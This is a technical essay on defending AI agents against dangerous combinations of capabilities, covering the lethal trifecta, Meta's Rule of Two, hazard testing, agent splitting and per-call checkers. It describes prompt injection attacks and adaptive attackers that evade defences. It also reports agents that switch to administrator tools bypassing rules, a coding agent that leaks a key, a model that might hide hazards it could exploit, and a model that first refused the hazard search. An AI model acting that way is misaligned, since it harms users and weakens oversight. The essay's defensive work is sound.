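The best-known list of hazards for AI agents has only one entry, which Willison named the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside. An attacker can steal data from an agent with all three through *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in content that the agent reads. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found this kind of data theft. The vendors usually fixed it by blocking the route through which data could leave, which removes the third element.

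Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published that October, broadens the triple. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of these properties in any session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes state or communicates externally.

In the terms used here, {A, B, C} is the only listed hazard, so there are three minimal repairs, and Meta gives an example of each. A travel assistant gives up C by having a person confirm every booking. A web research assistant gives up B by running its browser in a sandbox without the user's logins. A coding agent inside a company gives up A by filtering out material from untrusted authors.

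The rule is named after an older one for the Chrome browser. According to Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, the security team will generally not approve code that combines untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

#### Is it safe to have A and C without B?

Willison welcomed the rule in *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025), but objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of reading untrusted input and being able to change things as safe. An agent with both capabilities may do harm even without access to private data. The office agent has a hazard of this kind in {W, P}, where instructions on a web page trick it into making a payment.

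Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every sensitive system as well as private data. An agent without B can change only things that don't matter, such as files in an isolated sandbox. A company's bank account matters, so the ability to make payments counts as both B and C, and the rule forbids {W, P}. Meta also changed the diagram's label from "safe" to "lower risk".

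This answers the objection, but the protection now depends on somebody recognising which systems are sensitive. The office agent's capabilities could have these properties:

| Capability | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| W, read web pages | yes | | yes |
| M, read mail | yes | yes | |
| E, send email | | | yes |
| P, make payments | | yes | yes |
| S, run shell commands | | yes | yes |
| K, read credentials | | yes | |

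Adding any capability with property B to W completes the triple, as does adding any capability with property C to M. The single entry produces seven dangerous pairs: {W, M}, {W, S}, {W, K}, {W, P}, {M, E}, {M, S} and {M, P}. These include the two hazards that the handwritten list missed. They don't include {K, E} or {S, K}, because neither pair lets the agent take in untrusted content. In those cases the agent would leak a password or log in to the wrong system through its own error, and Meta says the rule doesn't sufficiently protect against agent mistakes.

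If the deployer uses both lists, the best repair withholds {P, S, M, K} and loses tasks worth 15 of the 26 units, compared with 6 for the original list alone. Deployers therefore have an incentive to keep the list short, since leaving off a hazard can reduce the value of the tasks lost but never increase it.

### How much can past incidents show?

A deployer might compile the list from recorded incidents by working out which hazard was behind each one. Suppose there are N incidents and the deployer chooses a withheld set that hits all N hazards. If past and future hazards are independent draws from the same distribution, a standard argument from learning theory limits how often the repair will miss a new one:

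1. Take any withheld set that would miss a new draw with probability greater than ε. The chance that it hits all N observed hazards is less than (1 − ε)^N, which is at most e^(−εN).
2. With n capabilities there are 2^n possible withheld sets. The chance that even one of the bad sets hits all N hazards is therefore at most 2^n · e^(−εN).
3. Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives ε = (n ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / N.

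With probability at least 1 − δ, the chance that the repair misses a newly drawn hazardous incident is at most (n ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / N. For n = 20 capabilities, N = 1,000 incidents and δ = 0.05, the bound is 1.7%. The 1.7% is a share of hazardous incidents, not of all the agent's tasks.

The bound holds for all withheld sets at once, so the deployer can look at the incidents first and then choose the set that prevents them while giving up the least. If the deployer commits in advance to withholding at most three capabilities, only 1,351 sets are possible, and the bound falls to 1.0%.

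Learning the underlying rules seems to need far more data. Spera states in the abstract that a number of recorded runs proportional to n^(2k)/ε is enough. For 20 capabilities (n), at most two premises per rule (k) and an error of 1% (ε), that would be about 16 million runs, ignoring constants. But Spera lists this kind of learning as an open problem in the same abstract, so the figure is not settled.

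The sampling bound doesn't hold against an attacker, who can look for the remaining hazards instead of drawing one at random. Willison describes a test of 12 published defences. In the original reports, almost no attacks succeeded against most of them, but attackers who could adapt beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

The bound also counts every incident equally, regardless of severity. A hazard that causes one incident in 10,000 has a 90% chance of not appearing in a sample of 1,000, and it might be the one that destroys the company's records. If the deployer adds a new tool, no past incident can involve it. Future incidents then come from a different distribution, and the calculation no longer applies.

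### Checking more combinations against the same list

Deployers can also look for hazards before an incident occurs. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, checked a collection of skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent. They described each skill by eight capabilities and listed ten dangerous patterns. Of 1,520 skills, 651 matched no pattern on their own. Those 651 skills form 211,575 pairs, 22.25% of which matched at least one pattern.

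Most of the matches were probably false alarms. A single person reviewed 200 of them after seeing the verdicts of two language models. Based on this review, an estimated 18% of all matches were real risks, with a 95% interval from 11% to 27%. Many errors came from the program that assigned capabilities to skills, which sometimes assigned a capability just because the documentation mentioned it.

Three of the ten patterns have three members, and each contains one of the shorter patterns, so the minimal hazards are seven pairs of capabilities. The only way to hit all seven pairs by withholding two capabilities is to withhold outbound network access and the ability to start programs.

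Checking groups of three or more skills against this list would reveal no new minimal hazards, because every forbidden pattern contains a dangerous pair of capabilities and at most two skills are needed to supply a pair. Any larger group that the list forbids therefore contains a forbidden skill or pair of skills. The check can't find patterns missing from the list. For example, none of the ten listed patterns includes exposure to untrusted content.

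### Testing agents for unlisted hazards

Finding new patterns requires testing what agents can do. Every subset of a safe set is safe, so the deployer should test the whole retained set together. In trials by Xie and colleagues with DeepSeek-V4, skills that were almost harmless separately did harm more than 90% of the time when paired. Some other models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had much lower rates, so a set of tools that passes with one model may fail with another.

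The result of an ordinary test depends on what the model is willing to do as well as on what its tools make possible. Wang and colleagues asked three Claude models to download a script and run it. In nine trials each, Haiku 4.5 always issued both commands, Sonnet 4.6 always refused, and Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight trials and refused in one. Six models from other companies complied with the same request most often when no skills were installed, in 17 of 18 trials, compared with 11 of 18 when the supposedly dangerous pair of skills was installed.

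A refusal therefore doesn't prove that the tools are safe together. Another model might comply, or the same model might comply with a more persuasive request. To find out what the tools can do together, the deployer should use the most compliant model available, or an ordinary program written to attempt the harm.

Inspecting the tools without running them can also miss the danger. *LatentTriad* (2026) uses a benchmark of 380 combinations of three skills, each with a clean version and versions that contain an attack. Only the task or the workspace files differ between versions, so a scanner that reads just the skill documents can't tell a clean version from one with an attack.

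#### How many sets need testing?

If hazards have at most three members, the deployer could test every set of up to three tools. There are 1,350 such sets among 20 tools and 20,875 among 50. One run of each isn't enough, because a hazard doesn't cause harm every time. If the harm occurs in about a third of runs, 12 runs per set reduce the chance of missing it to below 1%, for a total of 16,200 runs with 20 tools and 250,500 with 50. If the harm occurs in only one run in a hundred, each set needs 459 runs.

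Larger tests can each cover many small sets. Suppose the deployer divides 50 tools into four groups and runs four tests, each of which leaves out one group. Any three tools belong to at most three groups, so at least one test includes all three. The four tests cover all 20,875 sets of up to three tools. But each test gives the agent about 37 tools, and the agent may never try a dangerous combination of them together.

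When a large set fails, the deployer still has to work out which tools were responsible. Mathematicians call this *learning a hidden hypergraph*: the hazards are unknown, and each test shows only whether a chosen set contains at least one. If the tests are reliable, a binary search can find a minimal hazard:

1. Put the tools in any order and find the shortest unsafe stretch from the start. Its last tool belongs to every hazard in that stretch.
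2. Set that tool aside, and find the shortest stretch of the earlier tools that is unsafe when combined with it.
3. Repeat this until the tools set aside are unsafe by themselves. They form a minimal hazard.

For a hazard of three tools out of 50, this takes about 20 tests, while removing one tool at a time takes 50. Dana Angluin and Jiang Chen showed in 2006 that if all hazards have the same size, the number of tests sufficient to find every one grows roughly in proportion to the number of hazards and exponentially with their size.

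To confirm that a list is complete, the deployer must test every set of tools that contains no listed hazard but would contain one if any other tool were added. These are the sets that remain after withholding a minimal hitting set. The office agent has only four, and a reliable test of one of them, {W, M, K}, would reveal the unlisted hazard {W, K}. A list of ten pairs that share no tools would need 1,024 tests.

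A deployer can make one agent safe without a complete list, as long as the set of capabilities the agent keeps contains no dangerous combination. Most of the testing should therefore go into that set.

#### Asking the agent to find its own hazards

*AGENTGUARD* (Chen and Cong, 2025) automates the search with the agent's own model, which already has information about what the tools do. The model proposes dangerous sequences of tool calls, then writes and runs a test for each. If a test causes harm, a second agent writes a rule to block the sequence, and the system repeats the test to check whether the rule works.

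They tried this on one coding agent, which used GPT-4o. The model at first refused to look for hazards, then proposed some that relied on tools it didn't have. It made fewer of these errors when asked to list its tools first. It wrote working tests most of the time, but very few of its blocking rules took effect, usually because they referred to file labels that didn't exist. Newer models would probably write better rules.

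The main weakness is that Chen and Cong assume the model will report every dangerous sequence it can identify, and a better model wouldn't remove this weakness. A misaligned agent might leave out exactly the hazards it would use. A separate model could do the search instead, but it too would find only the hazards it can identify.

### When a test misses a hazard

If a test misses a harm, the implicit hitting set loop described earlier can stop early, at a retained set that is still unsafe.

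*SciTrace* (2026) gives an idea of how often this could happen. It evaluates a checker that examines an agent's whole sequence of tool calls in scientific work. In some tasks, an existing monitor had approved every call separately, but GPT-4o judged the complete run unsafe. The checker caught 78.8% of these cases.

Suppose each test of an unsafe office agent independently had the same 78.8% success rate. A loop that starts without a list needs five successful detections to reach {P, S, E}, and the chance of all five is 0.788⁵, or about 30%. The loop has a 21% chance of failing at the first test and withholding nothing.

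A good initial list makes the loop much more reliable. If the deployer already knows every original hazard except {W, M, E}, the loop needs only one detection, and its chance of success rises to 79%. Repeating the tests also helps if the misses are random, since three independent attempts would all miss a hazard only about 1% of the time. But repetition doesn't help if the checker can't recognise a kind of harm, because it will miss that harm every time.

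False alarms add sets that aren't really hazards, so the agent may lose more useful work than necessary, but they don't make the loop stop early. A deployer who cares mainly about safety should therefore prefer a checker that flags too much, and have a person review the hazards that require giving up the most useful work to break.

### General-purpose tools

Some hazards are hard to list because one tool can do the work of many others. Besides downloading web pages, the office agent's shell can usually send email if it has network access. If the company stores its credentials in ordinary files, the shell can also read those. The shell then provides both capabilities in {K, E}, so {S} is a hazard by itself, and withholding K and E does not prevent it while the agent still has S.

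Suppose {a, b, c} is a hazard and another tool g can imitate both a and b. Then {g, c} is unsafe too, but nobody would list it without considering what g can do. If g can also imitate c, it is unsafe alone, so the deployer must withhold or restrict it.

Lists based on properties, such as those in the lethal trifecta, have the same problem. Bernstein's default table tags the shell with access to private data and external communication, but not exposure to untrusted content. A shell alone therefore doesn't complete the triple, although a shell that can download web pages has all three properties. The program's defaults are stricter for whole coding agents, and assign all three properties to 16 of the 19 it supports.

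The capabilities a tool can imitate also depend on the model using it. A strong model with a shell may easily write a working email program that a weaker model couldn't. A list of hazards that was complete for one model could therefore be incomplete for its successor, even with the same tools, so a new model is a reason to repeat the tests.

### Treating unknown tools as dangerous

If a tool isn't in Bernstein's registry, the program assumes it has all three properties of the lethal trifecta and refuses to start an agent that would use it. This treats every unregistered tool as a hazard by itself, so the deployer must withhold it until somebody has described what it does. A missing entry makes the agent less useful rather than less safe. The check runs before the agent starts, so nothing the agent reads can affect the check.

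A tool's registration has to be updated when the tool changes. OpenAI recommends reviewing updates and new capabilities, and warns that connecting a tool doesn't authorise everything the tool can do. For sensitive actions, it advises requiring a new grant or stronger approval instead of silently extending the agent's access. If an update lets a mail connector send messages, the connector should therefore count as unknown until somebody reviews it again.

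This policy covers unknown tools, but not unknown combinations of known ones. It also relies on correct descriptions. If somebody wrongly registers a tool as having none of the three properties, the tool will pass. According to Bernstein's documentation, the check can't detect network access outside the declared tools. Operators can also reduce the check to a warning, which the documentation recommends while they introduce unfamiliar tools.

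A stricter policy would apply the same default to combinations. The deployer would keep a list of whole sets that have passed a test, and an agent could receive only capabilities that all belong to one of these sets. This needn't require many tests. For example, a deployer who used roles like those of Luo and colleagues would have about seven sets to test. The main drawback is that whenever a role later needs one more tool, the deployer has to test the whole enlarged set again.

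## When is something narrower than removal better?

Withholding a capability stops its harmless uses along with its harmful ones, and the harmless ones are usually far more common. The repair that gives up the least removes the office agent's email, partly because the agent might leak a password that way, although hardly any email contains a password. A narrower measure would stop only the dangerous uses, but to recognise them, the deployer needs information that a list of hazards doesn't include.

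### What a hazard leaves out

A hazard is a set of capabilities, so it doesn't record the order in which an agent uses them, the data it uses them on or the situation it is in. All of these matter in the example from Adam and colleagues, where a coding agent copied a configuration file containing a private key into a new project and then published the project. If the agent had published first and copied afterwards, nothing would have leaked until the next upload. Copying a file without a key would have been harmless, as would publishing to a server that only the key's owner can read.

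In a list of hazards, this leak is the pair {copy files, publish}. A coding agent that loses either capability can't do much ordinary work. Adam and colleagues argue that, because the same operation is desirable in one context and harmful in another, a fixed rule for all situations can stop such leaks only through a blanket restriction, such as cutting off the network.

Their argument applies to hazards whose members an agent often needs together, but many hazards aren't like that. For example, none of the office agent's tasks involves both reading web pages and making payments, so a deployer could keep {W, P} apart without looking at any data.

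### Dividing the capabilities among several agents

One way to keep capabilities apart is to divide them among isolated agents, so that no agent holds a whole hazard. Suppose one office agent gets {W, K} and another gets {M, E, P, S}. Neither set contains any of the five original hazards, and between them the agents can do six of the seven tasks, all except the server login, which needs both S and K. The task loss is 1, compared with 6 for the best removal. No safe arrangement can lose less, because {S, K} is itself a hazard.

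Mathematicians call this problem *hypergraph colouring*. Each agent is a colour, and the deployer must colour the capabilities so that no hazard is all one colour. With two agents, each holds exactly what the other lacks, so both sets must be hitting sets. {W, K} was one of the minimal hitting sets for the office agent, and the deployer now gives it to a second agent instead of withholding it from everyone. This doesn't work for every repair. {P, S, M, K} is also a minimal hitting set, but it contains the hazard {S, K}, so an agent that held it would be unsafe.

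Once the deployer learns that a web request can carry a password out, {W, K} joins the list. Any two of W, S and K are then dangerous together, so each needs a different agent and two agents are no longer enough. Dividing the capabilities into {W}, {K} and {M, E, P, S} works and still loses only the login. It also separates W from M, the other pair that becomes dangerous when web requests can send data out. With both new pairs on the list, the best removal loses 12.

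The difference is larger still if the deployer adds the seven pairs derived from Meta's Agents Rule of Two. Three agents with {W}, {M, K} and {E, P, S} again lose 1, while the best removal loses 15. But splitting doesn't eliminate a hazard with only one member. If the shell can download web pages, {S} is such a hazard, and any agent with the shell is unsafe.

#### How many agents does it take?

Finding the smallest number of agents is hard in general. If every hazard is a pair, deciding whether three agents are enough is NP-complete, because the map-colouring puzzle is a special case. If hazards can have three members, even deciding whether two are enough is NP-complete.

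A simple method still gives an upper limit on the number of agents needed. The deployer assigns the capabilities one at a time, giving each to the first agent that can take it without completing a hazard. Each hazard that includes the capability rules out at most one agent, the one that already holds all the hazard's other members. So if every hazard has at least two members and no capability belongs to more than k hazards, k + 1 agents are always enough. In the original list, W belongs to three hazards and no capability belongs to more, so this method needs at most four agents.

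The method doesn't account for tasks, however, so it may separate capabilities that a task needs together. Suppose the company also wants summaries of web pages sent by email. This task needs both W and E, which the two-agent division separates. The deployer can add a third agent with just {W, E}, since that pair isn't on the original list and more than one agent can have email.

If the deployer continues this way, every task gets its own agent, which has the same effect as starting a fresh session for each task. The deployer then doesn't have to search for the best division, but has more boundaries to maintain.

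#### How communication undoes the division

If the agents can communicate, the deployer has to consider their combined capabilities, and the division may achieve nothing. For example, the agent with {W, K} reads a payment demand on a web page and adds "pay this invoice" to a shared to-do list. The agent with {M, E, P, S} then pays it. A user who pastes one agent's answer into the other's conversation also connects them.

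A channel that carries data only to the agent with {W, K} would be safe under the original list, because each of the list's five hazards requires a stranger's instructions, a password or a downloaded program to pass from that agent to the other. For instance, the mail agent could send the web agent a question, and a person could read the answer.

But this assumes that W only brings information in. If web requests can send data out, a question that quotes private mail may leak that mail. The channel must also be one-way, which ordinary delegation is not.

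### Checking each call as it happens

A deployer who wants one agent to keep all its capabilities can put a checker between the agent and its tools. The checker looks at each call before it runs, when the file, the recipient and the earlier steps are all known.

Adam and colleagues propose a design of this kind for tools written by strangers, whose descriptions may be wrong. One of their example tools is supposed to write a file, but it also sends the length of the file's contents to a metrics service. The design works as follows:

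1. A program analyses the tool's code in advance and lists every kind of effect it could have, such as writing files or contacting the network.
2. The tool's developer puts a small sandbox around each effect. When the agent calls the tool, the sandbox compares the actual file path or address with rules sent along with the call.
3. The analysis also confirms that the developer has used the sandboxes everywhere and that the tool can't change the rules.

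The sandboxes are necessary because code analysis alone can't show which file a tool will write to. A deployer who relied only on the analysis would have to reject every tool that might write to the wrong place. In a trial on one real tool server, the prototype correctly checked the sandboxes and found effects that had no sandbox.

This design only enforces rules it is given, so it would stop the key from leaking only if a person or another program had already worked out that the agent must not publish that file.

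#### Restrictions that travel with the data

*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attaches the rules to the data instead. Every value carries a list of the places it may be sent. When a tool combines several values, the result may be sent only to places on all of their lists.

Suppose the configuration file may go only to the local disk, while the rest of the project may go to the disk or to GitHub. Once the agent copies the file into the project, the whole project may go only to the disk, so the checker blocks the upload to GitHub. Without that file, the agent can still publish the project. The deployer doesn't need to list {copy files, publish} as a hazard, but somebody has to label the configuration file correctly.

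Jiang and colleagues claim protection only for data movements the checker can see, and only if the tool descriptions are trustworthy. If the agent copies the key inside a shell command, for example, the restriction might not apply to the copy. Restrictions can also accumulate until the agent is hard to use. One confidential sentence in a long report would prevent the agent from sending the report anywhere the sentence isn't allowed to go.

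#### The cheapest change to a call

CAPSPLIT-IB, the defence in *Unsafe Only in Combination*, represents dangerous combinations as weighted hyperedges and repairs each unsafe call with the lowest-cost change that its constraints allow. It reduced aggregate attack success from 27.03% to 1.18% across tasks from the AgentDojo, InjecAgent and AgentDyn benchmarks. It also preserved more usefulness than defences based on data flows on tasks that depend on context.

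A rate of 1.18% may still be too high if an attacker can keep trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 69% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who learns from each failure could do better.

Finding the least disruptive change to one call is much easier than finding the least disruptive set of capabilities to withhold. When the agent proposes a call that would complete a hazard, it has already used the hazard's other members, and the checker can't undo those steps. Every hazard that the call would complete contains that call, so blocking it prevents all of them. Optimisation helps only when the checker can do something less drastic than blocking, such as removing a password from an email.

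#### How often does the optimal cut help?

In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) study this problem with a graph that records where the agent's data came from and which tools used it. Before a risky call runs, their system, also called PACE, computes a minimum cut that separates the call's effect from protected data, such as passwords, and from content from strangers. It can cut only connections that belong to the current call.

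Li and colleagues prove that when a cut is needed, the optimal one either blocks the call or cuts off every part of it that is connected to a dangerous source, whichever has the lower total weight. PACE can therefore choose between them in a single pass through the graph, without the general algorithm for minimum cuts.

Editing a call instead of blocking it is rarely an option. Removing a password from an email, for example, cuts the connection only if the replacement reveals nothing about the password, including its length, and the agent would have sent the email anyway. If the agent is sending the email because a stranger told it to, editing the text doesn't remove the stranger's influence. It is usually impossible to guarantee that a model would have made the same call without the dangerous data, so the system almost always has to block the call. On AgentDyn, PACE proposed a cut for 5,842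 of 6,647 checked calls, but it never edited a call instead of blocking it.

To avoid blocking so much useful work, PACE has a second check, which compares the effects of a call with permissions derived from the user's request. Text from the model or from a tool can't add to these permissions. If the request authorises a call that the cut would block, PACE can let it through. Li and colleagues measured what each check contributes, using one model, Qwen-3.8-27B, and a sample of tasks:

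| Defence | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: usefulness score | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: usefulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 37.4% | 76.8% | 25.0% | 66.7% |
| cut only | 0% | 13.6% | 0% | 0% |
| check against the request only | 0% | 64.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| complete system | 0% | 67.2% | 0% | 33.3% |

The cut alone stopped the attacks in these two samples but left the agent nearly useless. The check against the user's request gave almost the same protection with much less loss of usefulness. Li and colleagues also attribute most of the security gains to this check.

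Letting a blocked call through reopens the path that the cut would have closed, so the mathematical guarantee about data flows no longer applies to that call. Li and colleagues describe a stricter version of PACE that keeps the guarantee, but all their experiments use the version that can restore calls.

Across three models and the full versions of eight benchmarks, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14 more. Its usefulness scores were at most 2.9 percentage points below the undefended agent's. The drop was far larger on the AgentDyn sample above, so its size depends on the mix of tasks.

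Li and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker, a model that rewrote its malicious instructions after each failure, with up to 50 attempts at each of 30 goals. It achieved 21 goals against the undefended agent and none against PACE, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to 11.4%. However, all 30 goals required actions that the user's request didn't authorise. In an audit of 629 pairs of user tasks and attacks, the attacker's target action passed the authorisation check in 254 pairs, and the adaptive test included none of those. An attacker whose goal resembles the user's request might therefore be much harder to stop.

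### Asking the model to prefer weaker tools

The approaches so far limit what the model can do. A deployer can also try to influence which tools it chooses, by instructing or training it to use the least powerful one that is enough for the task.

Without such help, models often choose more powerful tools than they need. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, built 544 scenarios that each offer three ordinary tools and three with higher privileges. Any of the six can complete the task alone, but the first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error. The researchers counted how often an agent used a high-privilege tool before it had tried all the ordinary ones.

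Six of 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. In one scenario, a user wanted to enrol a student in a course. After one temporary error, the agent switched to an administrator's tool that bypassed all the enrolment rules, although it could have tried again or used two other ordinary tools.

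Tool failures caused many of these choices. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool first in only five scenarios, but it chose one in 13 scenarios after one ordinary tool had failed and in 35 after two had failed. A deployer who tests an agent only when every tool works could therefore miss most of these choices.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce unnecessary high-privilege choices. With one such method, Qwen2.5-7B's harm score fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of these choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes sense because the requests in these scenarios are harmless, so the model has no reason to refuse them.

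Yang and colleagues then trained models specifically to prefer weaker tools. The rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with little change in its general abilities. But in both training and testing, an ordinary tool always worked on the second call, so the models may have partly learned to try again, which would help less when a tool stays broken.

#### Labels that show each tool's power

A simpler measure is to tell the model how powerful each tool is. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) labelled every tool in the same 544 scenarios with its type of access (read, write or administer) and a privilege score from 1 to 10. They compared the labels with an instruction to use the least privilege and to retry tools at the same level first.

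For Qwen3.5-397B, labels reduced the share of scenarios with a premature high-privilege choice from 38.4% to 19.1%. The instruction reduced it to 9.9%, and both together reduced it to 2.9%. Labels about response times, which are unrelated to privilege, didn't meaningfully reduce the rate for any model.

These figures make the labels look more effective than they are. The measure stops counting once an agent has tried all three ordinary tools, even though each would have worked on a second call. With labels alone, many agents tried every ordinary tool once and then used a high-privilege tool anyway. The share of scenarios in which an agent used one at any point changed much less:

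| Model | No help | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3% | 76.5% | 69.1% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2% | 73.0% | 53.5% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.9% | 71.3% | 67.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 3.3% |

Claude's rates are low partly because it usually tried each ordinary tool once, reported the errors and stopped. As a result, it completed only 19.9% of the tasks without help. The instruction raised this to 32.0% by making the model retry more often.

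Labels don't have to be perfect. In a smaller test on two models, they kept most of their effect when 30% of the costs were random. But an attacker who can edit tool descriptions could label a dangerous tool as harmless, so the labels should come from a source the attacker can't change.

Even at the best rate in the table, 2.0%, an agent that did 100 such tasks, each independent of the others, would have about an 87% chance of using an unnecessary high-privilege tool at least once. Newer models may do better, but Parkinson and colleagues conclude that labels should complement enforcement rather than replace it.

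These studies also rate each tool separately, so a model that always picks the weakest sufficient tool can still complete a hazard. A preference for weaker tools is most useful when the agent has several tools for the same job, because the agent then uses the riskier ones less often.

### Choosing between removal and the alternatives

The approaches differ in what the deployer has to trust, how much useful work the agent loses, and what happens when a hazard is missing from the list:

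| Approach | What the deployer must trust | Useful work lost | If a hazard is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding capabilities | the list, and enforcement on every route to a withheld capability | every task that needs a withheld capability | it stays possible unless the agent happens to lack one of its members |
| Splitting them among agents | the list, enforcement, and isolation between agents | tasks that no single agent can do | it stays possible if one agent holds all its members |
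| Checking each call | the rules or labels, and a checker that sees every relevant call | harmless calls that the checker blocks | the checker may stop it if the labels cover the data and the effect |
| Influencing the model | the model, and the text that influences it | usually little, though some models give up more often | it stays possible but may become less likely |

Splitting keeps more capabilities in use than removal does, which can leave more room for unlisted hazards. The office agent's six capabilities form 15 pairs, four of which are on the original list. Of the other 11, the least disruptive removal leaves three available, because it keeps only W, M and K. The two-agent split leaves seven.

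A finer division into five agents with {W}, {M}, {K}, {P, E} and {S, E} leaves only two unlisted pairs possible and still loses only the server login. If the deployer can isolate the agents, this arrangement loses less useful work than any repair and is less exposed to pairs missing from the list. If the agents share a memory or a folder, they may be no safer than a single agent with every capability.

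A checker could stop a leak through the hazard {W, K} even though the list omits that pair, but only if it treats a web request as a way to send data out. Someone who overlooked this when writing the list would probably also leave it out of the checker's description of W.

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts*, make a similar point about their own method of hiding risky tools. They explain that it moves the need for trust to each tool's declared conditions, effects, risks and approvals, rather than removing it. PACE also depends on such declarations. The program that builds its graph and the one that verifies it use the same labels, so neither can detect a mistake in them. PACE refuses calls to tools it has no description for, but it can miss a hidden action inside a tool whose description looks complete, or a secret that the model has paraphrased.

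As with rules, correcting one description covers many hazards. Once the description of W includes sending data, a checker can apply it to passwords, mail and any other protected data.

The choice between removal and a checker also depends on how often someone attacks and how much damage a successful attack would do. Suppose the office agent's task values are weekly, so withholding email alone loses 5 units a week. If an attacker tries once a week and the checker misses 1.18% of attacks, withholding email is better only if one successful attack does more than about 424 units of damage. If the attacker tries 100 times a week and each success does the same damage, the threshold falls to about 4 units. These figures assume that the attacker can't learn to evade the checker, so the true thresholds are probably lower.

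A deployer can treat different hazards differently. A coding agent that constantly copies and publishes files could keep both capabilities, with a checker on each upload and an instruction to prefer the narrowest tool. If the agent has no reason to make payments, the deployer can withhold access to the company's bank account.
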